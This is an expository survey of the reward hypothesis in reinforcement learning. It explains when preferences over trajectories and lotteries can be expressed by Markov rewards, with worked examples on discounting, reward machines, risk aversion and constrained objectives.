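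Bowling and colleagues give only the half of this argument that starts with the first action, which corresponds to bread here. That half implies only that the owner must prefer cheese at the second shelf, so the contradiction requires both first steps.

The dirty tray halves the strength of a preference, so a multiplier can represent its effect. A multiplier can't represent the effect of a sandwich's first item, which reverses the direction of the preference.

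### One discount factor for every step

Most algorithms use a single γ, which is a stronger condition than the theorem's. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, shows that it excludes preferences with no obvious fault. A walker goes along a cliff forever on one of three paths, and may jump down a level but never climb back. Staying on the low path is worth 100, on the high path 50, and on the middle path 0. Some mixed routes also have utilities:

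- jump from the middle to the low path at once: 80
- walk one step on the middle path, then jump to the low path: 70
- jump from the high path to the middle and then to the low path: 70
- walk one step on the high path, then make both jumps: 60

With a fixed γ, the second route's utility of 70 is the reward for a middle step plus 80γ, so that reward is 70 − 80γ. Similarly, the reward for a step on the high path is 60 − 70γ. The middle reward is larger by 10(1 − γ), so at any γ below 1, staying on the middle path forever has a higher total reward than staying on the high path forever, which is the reverse of the correct order. At γ = 0.9, the middle path is worth −20 instead of 0, and the high path is worth −30 instead of 50.

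This argument relies on exact utilities, and therefore on preferences about lotteries. If only the order of these seven routes matters, a fixed discount factor can succeed. With γ = 0.9, for example, these rewards put them in the right order:

| Step | Reward with γ = 0.9 | Reward in Pitis's repair | Multiplier in Pitis's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk on the high path | 5 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Jump from high to middle | 0 | −2 | 0.9 |
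| Walk on the middle path | 0 | 0 | 0.875 |
| Jump from middle to low | −10 | −10 | 0.9 |
| Walk on the low path | 10 | 10 | 0.9 |

The last two columns give rewards and multipliers that reproduce Pitis's utilities exactly. They also give utilities to other routes, and with those included, even the order is out of reach for a fixed γ. Consider two comparisons for a walker who starts on the high path. Jumping to the middle, walking one step there and then jumping to the low path is worth 61, which beats 60 for one step on the high path followed by both jumps. But staying on the high path forever is worth 50, which beats −2 for jumping to the middle and staying there. Write h and m for the rewards for walking on the high and middle paths, and j for the jump between them. With a fixed γ, the two preferences become

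- j + γm > h + γj, so h < (1 − γ)j + γm
- h/(1 − γ) > j + γm/(1 − γ), so h > (1 − γ)j + γm

The walker prefers the middle path for a short stay on the way down but the high path for a permanent stay, and no rewards with a fixed discount can represent both preferences.

Pitis also proves that if a preference satisfies the paper's axioms and has a best policy, then for any fixed γ below 1, some reward makes that policy optimal and gives it the correct utility from every state. But the same reward may put the worse policies in the wrong order, as it does in the cliff example.

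Pitis's axioms allow multipliers above 1, as long as the far future eventually stops mattering. Earlier work by the economists Richard Meyer and Larry Epstein ruled these out, because repeating such a step before a good outcome would raise the utility of the whole sequence without limit. Pitis replies that the repetition may be impossible. In chess, for example, White can't play the same pawn move every turn, so a chess program doesn't need to evaluate such a game.

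### Does rationality require the extra axiom?

The usual argument for memorylessness is that the robot can't change its past. What it has already done is part of every future open to it, so it seems irrelevant to the choice between those futures. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add that in a Markov environment, the current state contains everything relevant to predicting what comes next, so it seems reasonable that it should also contain everything relevant to comparing possible futures.

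Economists reached a similar position about sixty years earlier. Pitis credits a 1960 paper by Tjalling Koopmans with the first axiomatic account of discounted additive utility. Koopmans studied streams of consumption over time. Under his stationarity axiom, if two streams start with the same first period, removing that period and moving everything else forward doesn't change which stream is better. Most later work of this kind assumed that any level of consumption could follow any other. The steps of a trajectory can't be combined so freely, since a robot can't leave a room it hasn't entered. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh say they need stronger axioms for this reason.

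However, the argument from the fixed past doesn't establish memorylessness. The sandwich owner agrees that the bread will stay on the tray, and wants cheese for exactly that reason. Memorylessness combines two conditions. The first is consistency over time, which means that what the owner now plans to take after bread is also what the owner will want once the robot has the bread. The second is that the past makes no difference, so the owner wants the same thing after bread as after cheese. The sandwich owner meets only the first condition.

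There is a strong case that rationality includes consistency over time. Bowling and colleagues state it as a separate axiom, sequential consistency, and note that it already follows from independence. They illustrate a violation with a person who would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but takes the $100 when the hundredth day arrives. The sandwich owner never abandons a plan in this way, so the objection to self-defeating plans doesn't support the extra axiom.

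The argument from prediction is also weaker than it looks, because a state can contain enough information to predict events but not enough to judge them. Both shelves hold bread and cheese whatever the robot is carrying, so a designer can leave the tray out of the state and still predict what the robot will find. But the state has to include the tray if the designer wants to judge whether the robot has collected lunch.

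The worth of a step often depends on earlier steps. Handing someone £10 is a gift if nothing came before it, but a repayment if the agent borrowed £10 from them last week. Economists call some effects of this kind complementarity over time, and Pitis notes that the usual assumptions behind discounted utility exclude them. Pitis also cites a 2002 review of human behaviour by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, who concluded that the discounted utility model "has little empirical support". Pitis replies that people often behave irrationally. That is true, but it helps the model only if the behaviour in question is irrational, and the two sides disagree about whether complementarity is.

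A defender of the axiom can add the missing facts to the state, which Pitis shows is always possible in principle. Two histories count as the same state if they end in the same place and lead to the same preferences about what follows. The preference is then memoryless by construction, although the number of states may become infinite. The axiom becomes a condition on how the designer describes the world, not on how a person should value things, so a person whose preferences break it under one description may still be rational.

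Pitis also objects to ranking trajectories at all. Suppose a driver overtakes on a blind bend and nothing is coming. The run was good judged by what happened but reckless judged by what could have happened, and how reckless depends on what the driver would have done about an oncoming car. Someone could rank this run above a slower one by its outcome and below it by its risk. Pitis therefore defines preferences over prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a complete policy, so that the risks still count. The drawback, which Pitis admits, is that people can't easily say which of two prospects they prefer, whereas they can watch two runs and choose.

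### Combining goals with different discount factors

A preference can also fail to be memoryless because it combines two goals that are each memoryless. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of a procrastinator who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, since its pleasure is mostly immediate. A day of work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The value of a plan is the sum of its two returns:

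| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for one day and work from then on. But an agent that ignores the past chooses from the same table every morning. It plays today, intends to start work tomorrow, and does the same the next day. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan of the four.

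The totals violate memorylessness. Playing for one day and then working totals 3.20, while working every day totals 3.00. Adding a day of play to the start of both plans reverses their order, because the first plan then totals 3.18 and the second 3.20. There is only one state, and playing is the same step each time, so no Markov reward can represent these totals, even with a separate discount for each kind of step.

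Pitis proves that the problem is general. Suppose that each goal and the combined preference satisfy the four axioms, and that two lotteries which tie on every goal also tie overall. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined utility must then be a weighted sum of the separate utilities, apart from a constant. Let the weights of two goals be w₁ and w₂ and their discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. Now take two futures that could follow the same step, and let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between them on each goal. There are two ways to compute how much the combined utility differs once the step is in front:

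- Discount each goal separately, then combine: w₁γ₁d₁ + w₂γ₂d₂
- Combine the goals, then apply one overall discount γ: γ(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂)

If the combined preference is memoryless, the two results must agree for every pair of futures. A pair that differs only on the first goal gives γ = γ₁, and a pair that differs only on the second gives γ = γ₂. A Markov combination therefore works only if the two discount factors are equal. We have no reason to expect equal discount factors from, for example, a couple who share a household robot.

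To remedy this, Pitis lets the weights depend on history. After each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Another day of play followed by work then scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while working from that point on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts working. The agent carries out its original plan, but the reward for playing depends on the past.

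This is a better case against the extra axiom than the sandwich example, because the designer hasn't left any physical fact out of the state. Each goal has its own Markov reward, and the history matters only because of how the goals combine. One could reply that everyone's goals should use a single correct discount factor, a possibility Pitis raises and leaves open.

Pitis also doubts that an agent should follow its first plan forever. Under strict consistency, the agent's initial preferences determine all its later choices, so an agent that serves several generations would bind people to their ancestors' wishes. Pitis suggests a compromise in which the influence of earlier preferences gradually fades.

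### Reward as a notation

Abel and Ho view reward as a notation for preferences, which also helps to make sense of these axioms. They borrow the distinction in linguistics between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. Rewards are the basic symbols, and adding and discounting are the rules for combining them. The Markov Reward Theorem describes exactly which preferences this notation can express. A preference is not irrational just because the notation cannot express it.

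On this view, choosing a notation means trading off what it can express against how easy it is to compute with. Abel and Ho list several notations for goals that can express more than Markov rewards. Most of them, including temporal logic, still support dynamic programming, but lexicographic goals, where one aim takes absolute priority over another, do not.

Two different rewards can also mean the same thing. Abel and Ho give the example of potential-based shaping, in which a designer adds a bonus for progress and a matching penalty for losing it. A marathon runner might earn a bonus for each improvement on the previous day's time. Without the penalty, the runner's best strategy would be to repeatedly slow down and then improve. Adding the penalty gives the bonuses the same form as path-oblivious utilities, so a loop earns nothing extra and the best behaviour stays the same.

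Potential-based bonuses can change the meaning of a reward, depending on what we want it to rank. Without discounting, the total bonus for a run is the potential of its last state minus the potential of its first. Two runs with the same first and last states therefore keep their order, but the order of two short clips can change if they end in different states. Suppose two clips both start at a potential of 0. One has a return of 5 and ends at a potential of 2, and the other has a return of 4 and ends at a potential of 4. With the bonuses, their scores become 7 and 8, which reverses their order.

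## Does letting the reward remember the past remove the problem?

For runs that end, it does. With the history-dependent reward that Bowling and colleagues describe, the return can reproduce any ranking of finished runs that has a utility, and the proof is short. Write h₀ for the empty run, h₁ for the run after one step, and so on up to the finished run hₙ. The reward for step k is the change in utility that the step brings about:

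rₖ = u(hₖ) − u(hₖ₋₁)

Without discounting, the return is then

[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + … + [u(hₙ) − u(hₙ₋₁)] = u(hₙ) − u(h₀)

Every utility between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, making this a telescoping sum. If the empty run has a utility of 0, every finished run's return equals its utility.

The listener who saves the best track for last shows how this works. The utilities in this table fit that listener's preferences:

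| Run | Utility | Reward for first track | Reward for second track |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 2 | |
| y | 1 | 1 | |
| x then y | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| y then x | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Track x earns 2 as an opener and 3 after y. No Markov reward can do this in a player with a single state.

The method also works for the owner who thinks no number of cups excuses a breakage, because the reward for a cup can now depend on how many came before it. Suppose the reward is ½ for the first cup, 1/6 for the second, 1/12 for the third and 1/(n(n + 1)) for the nth. The total for any number of cups is then less than 1, so a penalty of 1 per breakage always outweighs it, and more cups are still better than fewer.

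A complete, transitive ranking of finished runs always has a utility if there are finitely many states and actions, because we can then list the runs one by one. But if the ranking has a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, we can't assign the three runs numbers that match it, however much the reward depends on the past.

### Rewards for unfinished runs

The designer can also give zero reward until the run ends, then give the run's whole utility as the final reward. This is the same formula with a utility of 0 for every unfinished run. The designer can assign any values to unfinished runs without changing a finished run's return, because those values cancel in the sum. Potential-based shaping relies on the same cancellation.

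The values given to unfinished runs still matter if something may interrupt the robot, since the return then equals the value of the run so far. They also affect learning. If the only reward comes at the end, the robot has to work out which of its actions affected that reward. To give useful feedback earlier, the designer needs to know how good a half-finished run is, which can be harder to judge than a finished one.

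With discounting, the designer has to divide the reward for step k by γᵏ⁻¹ to undo the discount. At γ = 0.9, this multiplies the fiftieth reward by about 175.

Endless runs are an exception. Suppose the owner wants the robot to keep visiting its charger forever and doesn't care about anything else. Then all successful runs must have the same return, say 1, and all failures must have another, say 0. Now let the robot stay away from the charger until its running total is close to 0, visit it repeatedly until the total is close to 1, and keep alternating in this way. The total must get close to 0 each time the robot stays away long enough, because a robot that never went back would fail. It must get close to 1 after enough visits, because a robot that kept visiting would succeed. The alternating robot visits its charger forever, so its return should be 1, but its running total never settles.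 So no reward can express this goal, even if it depends on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues avoid such cases by defining goals as preferences over finite histories.

### One bit repairs the sandwich

A designer rarely needs the whole history. For the sandwich, it is enough to record which item the robot took from the first shelf, which is one bit of information. The second shelf then becomes two states, and these are all the rewards:

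| State | Take bread | Take cheese |
|---|---|---|
| First shelf | 0 | 0 |
| Second shelf, bread on the tray | 0 | 1 |
| Second shelf, cheese on the tray | 1 | 0 |

Both runs that make a sandwich now have a return of γ, and the other two have a return of 0. The earlier impossibility proof no longer applies because it relied on the good and bad runs containing the same steps overall, and taking cheese with bread on the tray is now a different step from taking cheese with cheese on the tray. The new reward also works when the first shelf runs out of bread, since the agent takes cheese and then bread.

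Bowling and colleagues credit a repair of this kind to *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), which resolves the two-action counterexample by constructing new states, a method called state augmentation.

The agent sometimes needs to see the extra bit too. Suppose the first shelf has only bread on half of all days and only cheese on the others. If the reward depends on the tray but the agent's choice depends only on the shelf, the return ranks every run correctly, but the agent makes a sandwich only half the time. If its state includes the bit, the agent always makes one. Abel and colleagues asked whether making rewards depend on history means the state must change as well. This example shows that it sometimes must when the agent's policy depends only on the state.

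### Reward machines

A designer can write down such a memory as a reward machine, a small automaton with its own fixed, finite set of states. A detector reports events such as "the agent has picked up coffee", each event can move the machine to another state, and the machine's state determines which rewards apply. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes these automata in detail.

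In one example, an agent has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a "no coffee" state, in which entering the office earns nothing. Picking up coffee moves it to a "has coffee" state, in which entering the office earns 1 and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration ends the task without a reward. The reward for entering the office isn't Markov if the state is only the agent's position, but it is if the state also includes the machine's state, so ordinary learning methods work on these combined states.

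A reward machine can distinguish histories by patterns such as "coffee, then the office, with no decoration in between". It can count up to any number the designer fixes in advance, but it can't count without limit, so it can't record how many times the agent has visited a place. Eighteen states are enough for the tea party with seventeen guests, one for each number of cups from 0 to 16 and one for 17 or more. The shrinking cup rewards need an unlimited count, so no reward machine can produce them exactly.

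*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack to reward machines. A stack is a pile of symbols that the machine can add to or remove from only at the top. With a stack, a designer can reward an agent for finding treasure in a maze and then going back by exactly the same route. The machine adds each move to the pile on the way in and removes it on the way out. Without a stack, no fixed number of machine states is enough for this if the route can be any length.

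The memory can sometimes be learned instead of written by hand. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives algorithms for an agent that doesn't know the reward rule in advance, such as a rule that rewards delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it and hasn't yet received it. The agent learns an automaton from its experience and adds the automaton's state to its own. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) trains a neural network with a running memory on labelled trajectories. The network supplies the rewards, and its memory becomes part of the agent's state. But a learned memory may leave out something that matters, and then the original problem returns.

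### Keeping a running total

Some goals depend on amounts instead of patterns. Suppose the robot passes a long row of shelves and the owner wants as many sandwiches as possible. The number of sandwiches is the smaller of the number of pieces of bread and the number of pieces of cheese. It rises by 1 when the robot takes the item it has less of, and otherwise stays the same. A reward machine can't track this for a row of unlimited length, but two running totals can. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives a similar case, in which an agent collects two kinds of reward and wants the smaller total to be as large as possible. Its best choice can depend on how much of each it already has.

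*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) calls such a running total "stock". It starts at a value c₀ that the designer chooses, and each reward r changes it from c to (c + r)/γ. Dividing by γ keeps past rewards in proportion to future ones. After t steps, the stock plus the remaining return is 1/γᵗ times the sum of the starting stock and the whole return.

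The designer then chooses a function f that scores each final stock. Without discounting, the new reward for a step is f(new stock) − f(old stock), which is the telescoping formula again. For an owner who wants exactly seven cups, the designer can start the stock at −7 and let f(c) = −|c|, so the goal is to finish as close to 0 as possible. Each of the first seven cups then earns 1, and each further cup earns −1.

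With discounting, the method works only for some functions. There must be a number α for which

f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0)

for every c, and the new reward becomes αf(new stock) − f(old stock) + (1 − α)f(0), with α as its discount factor. The function −|c| qualifies, with α = γ. A function that gives 1 to totals above 5 and 0 to the rest doesn't, because multiplying a total of 5.2 by 0.9 moves it below the line. Tasks without a fixed limit on their length also require f to have no sudden jumps.

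Ávila Pires and colleagues used stock to train an agent on the video game Pong. They could make the same trained agent finish with different chosen scores by changing the initial stock.

Stock records amounts but not what produced them. If the goal is a function of an undiscounted total, playing x then y is as good as playing y then x, so the method can't help the listener who cares about order. The agent also needs up-to-date totals after training, when there may be nobody to supply rewards. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) suggests that the agent can keep using a model of expected rewards learned during training, but any errors in the model then go into the totals.

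### What more memory costs

The amount of memory needed depends on how many different pasts must be distinguished. After thirty shelves, there are two possibilities for the last item taken, 31 for the number of pieces of bread, and more than a billion for the full list of choices. Pitis puts the number of histories of length H at up to the order of (S + A)ᴴ, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. But the procrastinator who combines goals with different discount factors needs only one extra number per goal.

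An agent that learns a separate value for each combined state needs experience of all of them. If it takes cheese when bread is already on the tray, it learns nothing about taking cheese when cheese is already there. Reward machines can reduce the experience needed, because the designer can give the agent the machine's rules. The agent can then work out from one real step what it would have earned in each of the machine's other states, and learn from all of these cases.

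In the maze, the policy might need to depend on the entire stack. Four directions give about a million possible sequences of ten moves, and each further move multiplies that number by four. But on the way back, the agent needs only the top symbol to choose its next move. Varricchione and colleagues give a test for whether the top few symbols are always enough, but running it requires first solving the version with the full stack.

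### When the state already contains the path

In some environments, the designer doesn't need to add any memory. Suppose the agent always starts in the same place and there is only one way to reach each state. The environment is then a tree, so each state determines the whole history that led to it. The telescoping reward is therefore already Markov, and it can reproduce any ranking of finished runs that a utility function can represent.

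The sandwich problem arises because two branches rejoin at the second shelf. In a tree, the two choices would lead to different second shelves. No two runs would share a last step, so the designer could make each run's utility the reward for its last step.

Language models usually work in an environment like this. They write text in small pieces called tokens, and the state is normally the whole text so far. Each token extends the text and nothing is erased, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. The two-step impossibility therefore doesn't apply to a scorer that reads the whole text. If such a scorer ranks finished texts wrongly, the cause is either the scorer or the rule for combining its scores.

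Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show how the scorer itself can cause errors. A typical reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes a score from that list. If two answers have the same representation, they get the same score, even if people clearly prefer one of them. A richer representation can separate them, but it can also expose cycles in the combined judgements of many people, and no score can fit a cycle. In tests on three sets of human preferences, the total error was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size.

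Adding up scores can also rank runs wrongly when each score is accurate. Suppose a scorer estimates the chance of success after every step. A successful run gets 0.5, 0.7 and 1, which add up to 2.2. A longer, failed run gets 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0, which add up to 2.3. If both runs start from an estimate of 0.4, adding up the changes in the estimate instead gives 0.6 for the success and −0.4 for the failure.

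In *RewardFlow*, Feng, Han and colleagues (2026) reward changes of this kind. They train language models on tasks such as household chores in a text-based simulation. They map the states the model reached over several attempts at the same task, and give a state a higher value the fewer steps it is from a known success. The reward for an action is the change in this value. If a successful run and a failed run start in the same state and the map includes all their steps, the successful run always has the higher total, unless the map wrongly marks the failed run's last state as a success.

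These rewards ranked trajectories correctly but were not sufficient for training. On the household tasks, a small model trained on them alone succeeded 7.0% of the time. It succeeded 59.4% of the time when trained only on final outcomes, and 75.5% when trained on both. The training method compares each step reward with the rewards for other actions taken from the same state rather than adding up the step rewards, so this result doesn't contradict the telescoping formula.

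The tree structure is also lost if the model no longer has the whole text. An agent on a long task may drop old messages or replace them with a summary. Two different histories can then have the same summary, and a scorer that reads only the summary has the sandwich problem again.

### Does memory rescue the reward hypothesis?

Letting the reward depend on the entire past makes the hypothesis true, but only trivially, because the designer must already have a utility for every run and the reward only divides that utility among the steps. The hypothesis then amounts to little more than the claim that goals satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

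Ávila Pires and colleagues see more practical value in the construction. They suggest that designers may struggle to write rewards partly because they haven't yet identified the utility they want to maximise. Once they have, the formula supplies the reward. But the formula also works for a wrong utility, so letting the reward depend on past events can make a utility expressible without correcting a mistake in choosing it.

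A version of the hypothesis with limited memory would be a stronger claim, for example that a small reward machine is enough for any goal people actually have. That could be false, and whether it is depends on what people want, so a theorem about rewards can't settle it.

Even a perfect record of the past leaves out what would have happened otherwise, so it can't show how reckless the driver on the blind bend was. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives another example, the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". A robot could follow the same path through two buildings without turning back, and its record would be the same in both even if the door behind it was locked in only one.

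## Can a reward rank every trajectory correctly and still choose wrongly under risk?

It can, because a ranking of trajectories fixes only their order, while a choice between lotteries also depends on how far apart they are in value. Suppose a robot can bring five cups from the kitchen or climb to a shelf that holds eleven. When it climbs, it slips half the time and brings none. The owner prefers more cups to fewer, but would rather have five for certain than an even chance of eleven. Two different rewards put the three possible runs in the right order:

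| | 1 per cup | Less for the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs and brings eleven cups | 11 | 9 |
| Brings five cups from the kitchen | 5 | 5 |
| Climbs and slips | 0 | 0 |
| Expected return of climbing | 5.5 | 4.5 |

An agent that maximises expected return climbs when the reward is 1 per cup, but goes to the kitchen, as the owner wants, when the shelf has the lower reward.

The agent's choice depends on where the middle run's reward lies between the worst and the best. At 1 per cup, five cups are 5/11 of the way from worst to best, so the agent climbs whenever its chance of success is above about 45%. With the other reward, they are 5/9 of the way, so it climbs only when that chance is above about 56%. The reward of 1 per cup is therefore a specification failure, which the designer can correct by changing one number.

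### When the order leaves no room for caution

The correction is easy because there are only three runs. When the same steps recur in many runs, changing one reward changes the return of every run that contains that step. For example, suppose a robot brings a full tray (reward 10), half a tray (reward 5) or nothing at each step, forever, with γ = ½. Bringing half a tray every time has a return of 10. A coin toss between always bringing full trays (return 20) and always bringing nothing also has an expected return of 10. A cautious owner prefers the steady half trays, so the designer lowers the reward for a full tray to 9, which lowers the expected return of the coin toss to 9.

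Suppose a run produces a full tray, nothing for two steps, half a tray, and then nothing forever. Under the original reward, its return was 10 + 5/8 = 10.625, just above the return from steady half trays. Under the new reward, its return is 9.625, just below. If the owner agreed with the original order, the designer has corrected the choice about the gamble but now ranks these two runs, whose outcomes are certain, in the wrong order.

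No other choice of numbers avoids this. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate prove that if two Markov rewards with the same γ of at least ½ put all endless sequences of steps in the same order, including ties, then their returns satisfy

G₁ = bG₂ + a

where a and b are constants and b is positive. Such a change has no effect on any choice between lotteries. Once a Markov reward ranks every sequence correctly, its attitude to risk is therefore settled too.

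The reason is that a run can mix steps much as a lottery mixes runs. Let three kinds of step have rewards l < m < h. If γ is at least ½, a run made only of high and low steps can give the high ones any share p of the total discounted weight. At γ = ½, this holds because every number between 0 and 1 can be written in binary. When p = (m − l)/(h − l), the mixed run ties with taking the middle step forever. Any other reward that preserves this tie must have the same value of (m − l)/(h − l). This applies to any three kinds of step, so the two rewards can differ only by the constants a and b.

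Economists usually model risk aversion with a concave function of an amount, such as its logarithm or square root, which rises less steeply as the amount grows. Skalse and Abate conclude that no Markov reward can reproduce any of the standard concave functions of a return.

The theorem needs a condition on γ, though the paper leaves this open. At γ = 0.1, rewards of 0, 5 and 11 order all sequences the same way as rewards of 0, 5 and 9, because the first step where two sequences differ always determines which ranks higher. But few designers use such a low γ.

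The theorem also assumes that any step can follow any other. In a tree, where each state determines the whole path to it, a designer can apply any function to the return. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight because the designer would have to know the environment in detail, and the reward might not work in another one. Their objection is weaker for text from a language model, because the designer already knows that each token is added to the text before it.

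### Two replies, and a case where memory is enough

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that a goal like this violates an axiom of rational choice, or that the state leaves out something the goal depends on. Bowling and colleagues make both replies. The axiom is usually independence, under which adding the same chance of a third option to two lotteries never reverses the preference between them.

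The cautious cup owner breaks none of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if the caution comes from a utility for each run. Suppose this utility is the square root of the total number of cups, without discounting. The right choice then depends on how many cups the owner already has. With no cups yet, five for certain have a utility of √5 ≈ 2.24, and an even chance of eleven or none has an expected utility of ½√11 ≈ 1.66, so the owner prefers the safe option. With 100 cups already, the safe option has a utility of √105 ≈ 10.25 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 10.27, so the owner prefers the gamble.

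If the state records the total number of cups so far, the designer can reward each step with the change in the square root of that total. The return is then the square root of the final number of cups. This return ranks runs whose outcomes are certain exactly as before and also makes the right choices between gambles, so the reply about the state fully succeeds here.

One form of risk aversion doesn't need the extra memory, provided that each step can have its own discount. Take the utility 1 − e^(−αc), where c is the undiscounted total and α sets the degree of caution. Adding a step with reward r to the start of a run h gives

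u(t·h) = (1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr)u(h)

This has the form the Markov Reward Theorem requires when rewards aren't negative. If e^(−α) = ½, each cup gives a reward of ½ and halves the value of everything after it. Skalse and Abate's theorem doesn't rule out this construction, because it applies only to rewards with a fixed γ.

### Penalising variance

Some cautious goals are not defined by assigning a utility to each run. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) covers risk measures that depend only on the probability distribution of returns. One is conditional value-at-risk, the average return over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. When a run is certain, conditional value-at-risk equals that run's return, so it can rank options differently from expected return only when at least one option is a lottery over runs.

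Bowling and colleagues discuss a goal that subtracts a penalty for variance, a measure of how widely outcomes spread around their mean. Chance first gives the agent 0 or 1, and then the agent chooses another 0 or 1. If the two chance outcomes are equally likely and the penalty is three times the variance, the policies score as follows:

| Policy for the second reward | Possible totals | Mean | Variance | Score |
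|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Opposite of the chance outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Same as the chance outcome | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

With any penalty above twice the variance, the agent should choose the opposite of what it got by chance, but it can't if its state doesn't record that outcome. Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem to a violation of temporal γ-indifference and say that enlarging the state solves it.

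Recording the chance outcome in the state only partly fixes this. A reward of 1 for choosing the opposite of that outcome then makes the desired policy optimal. But this policy differs from "always 1" only when the chance outcome is 1, where it chooses 0 instead of another 1. Any reward that ranks it higher must therefore give "1, then 0" a higher total than "1, then 1". If each run were certain to happen, it would have no variance, so the goal would score the two runs 1 and 2 and rank them in the opposite order. Even when the state records the full history, a reward must misrank either the two runs or the two policies.

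The goal also violates independence, and here the reply about rationality is persuasive, because "Always 1" never gives a lower total than the recommended policy and gives a higher one half the time. Someone who asks for a variance penalty probably wants protection from bad outcomes, which a concave utility provides without removing good ones.

The agent would also change its mind after a lucky 1, because no uncertainty would remain and applying the same goal again from that point would favour taking the second 1. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization* (2026) describes pre-commitment, the usual remedy for goals that are inconsistent over time, in which the decision-maker chooses a complete plan at the start and then follows it.

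### Limits on an average

In a constrained task, the agent maximises one expected return while keeping another above a threshold. Csaba Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the example of a government that wants to limit the spread of a virus while keeping the economy productive. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) formulates reach-avoid problems with a required safety level this way.

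Bowling and colleagues show how such a goal can break independence. An agent chooses L or R twice, and each run has a main score and a second score, which we can think of as safety:

| Run | Main score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to get the highest expected main score with an expected safety score of at least 0. Lottery A gives RL or RR with equal probability, and lottery B always gives LL. A has an expected main score of 0.5 and an expected safety score of 0, so it meets the safety requirement. B has a higher main score, but its safety score of −1 fails the requirement, so A is better.

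Now suppose the designer replaces each lottery with a coin toss between it and RR. The mixture with A has a main score of 0.25 and a safety score of 0.5. The mixture with B has a main score of 0.5 and a safety score of 0, which is still acceptable because the safe run makes up for the unsafe one. Since both mixtures are acceptable, B's is better for its higher main score, even though the designer added the same option to both.

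Adding memory to the state can't help, because the state must already record the first action. If L and R led to the same state, the safety scores of LL and RR would have the same sum as those of LR and RL, but the first sum is 0 and the second is −2. A Markov reward can therefore give the four runs any returns and rank them in any order, so the failure concerns only lotteries over the runs.

Replacing the safety limit with a single reward, main score + λ × safety score, doesn't work. Szepesvári shows why with an example in which only the immediate reward counts. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which scores 0 on both measures, or move right, which scores 1 on the main measure and −1 on safety. An agent that starts on the right scores 1 on both. Suppose the agent starts on the left 75% of the time, and expected safety must be at least 0. It should then move from the left exactly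 a third of the time, for an expected main score of 0.5, compared with 0.25 if it never moved.

With a penalty of λ per move, moving earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0. The agent always moves if λ is below 1 and never moves if λ is above 1. At λ = 1 all policies earn the same, including the policy of always moving, which violates the limit. Szepesvári describes methods that keep adjusting λ while the agent learns, but these no longer maximise one fixed reward.

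The best choice on the left also depends on how often the agent starts on the right. If it starts on the left only 60% of the time, it should move two-thirds of the time. This dependence is odd if we consider only what to do on the left, but reasonable for someone who has to keep a whole fleet's average within a limit. A regulator could rationally set such a limit, but would then care about the mixture of runs as well as each run.

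If instead no single run may have a negative safety score, the designer can penalise LL, LR and RL so that they rank below RR. In other environments the agent may need to remember its running safety score, which can be added to the state. If the owner won't accept any probability of a violation, their preferences break continuity, and a finite penalty may not be enough.

### Weighing several goals

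Multi-objective tasks, which include constrained tasks, rank policies by their expected returns on several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that if a Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking, so can a weighted sum of the original rewards. Except in degenerate cases, a Markov reward therefore cannot rank policies by their lowest expected return, by how many thresholds they meet, or by one reward first with the others used only to break ties.

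The sandwich example shows why it matters whether such a rule applies to each run or to the averages across runs. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot brings home two pieces of bread and no cheese, or two pieces of cheese and no bread. The average is one piece of each, so the minimum of the averages is 1, even though the robot never brings home a sandwich. An owner who wants sandwiches should take the minimum within each run and then average, which is possible with a record of what the robot is carrying.

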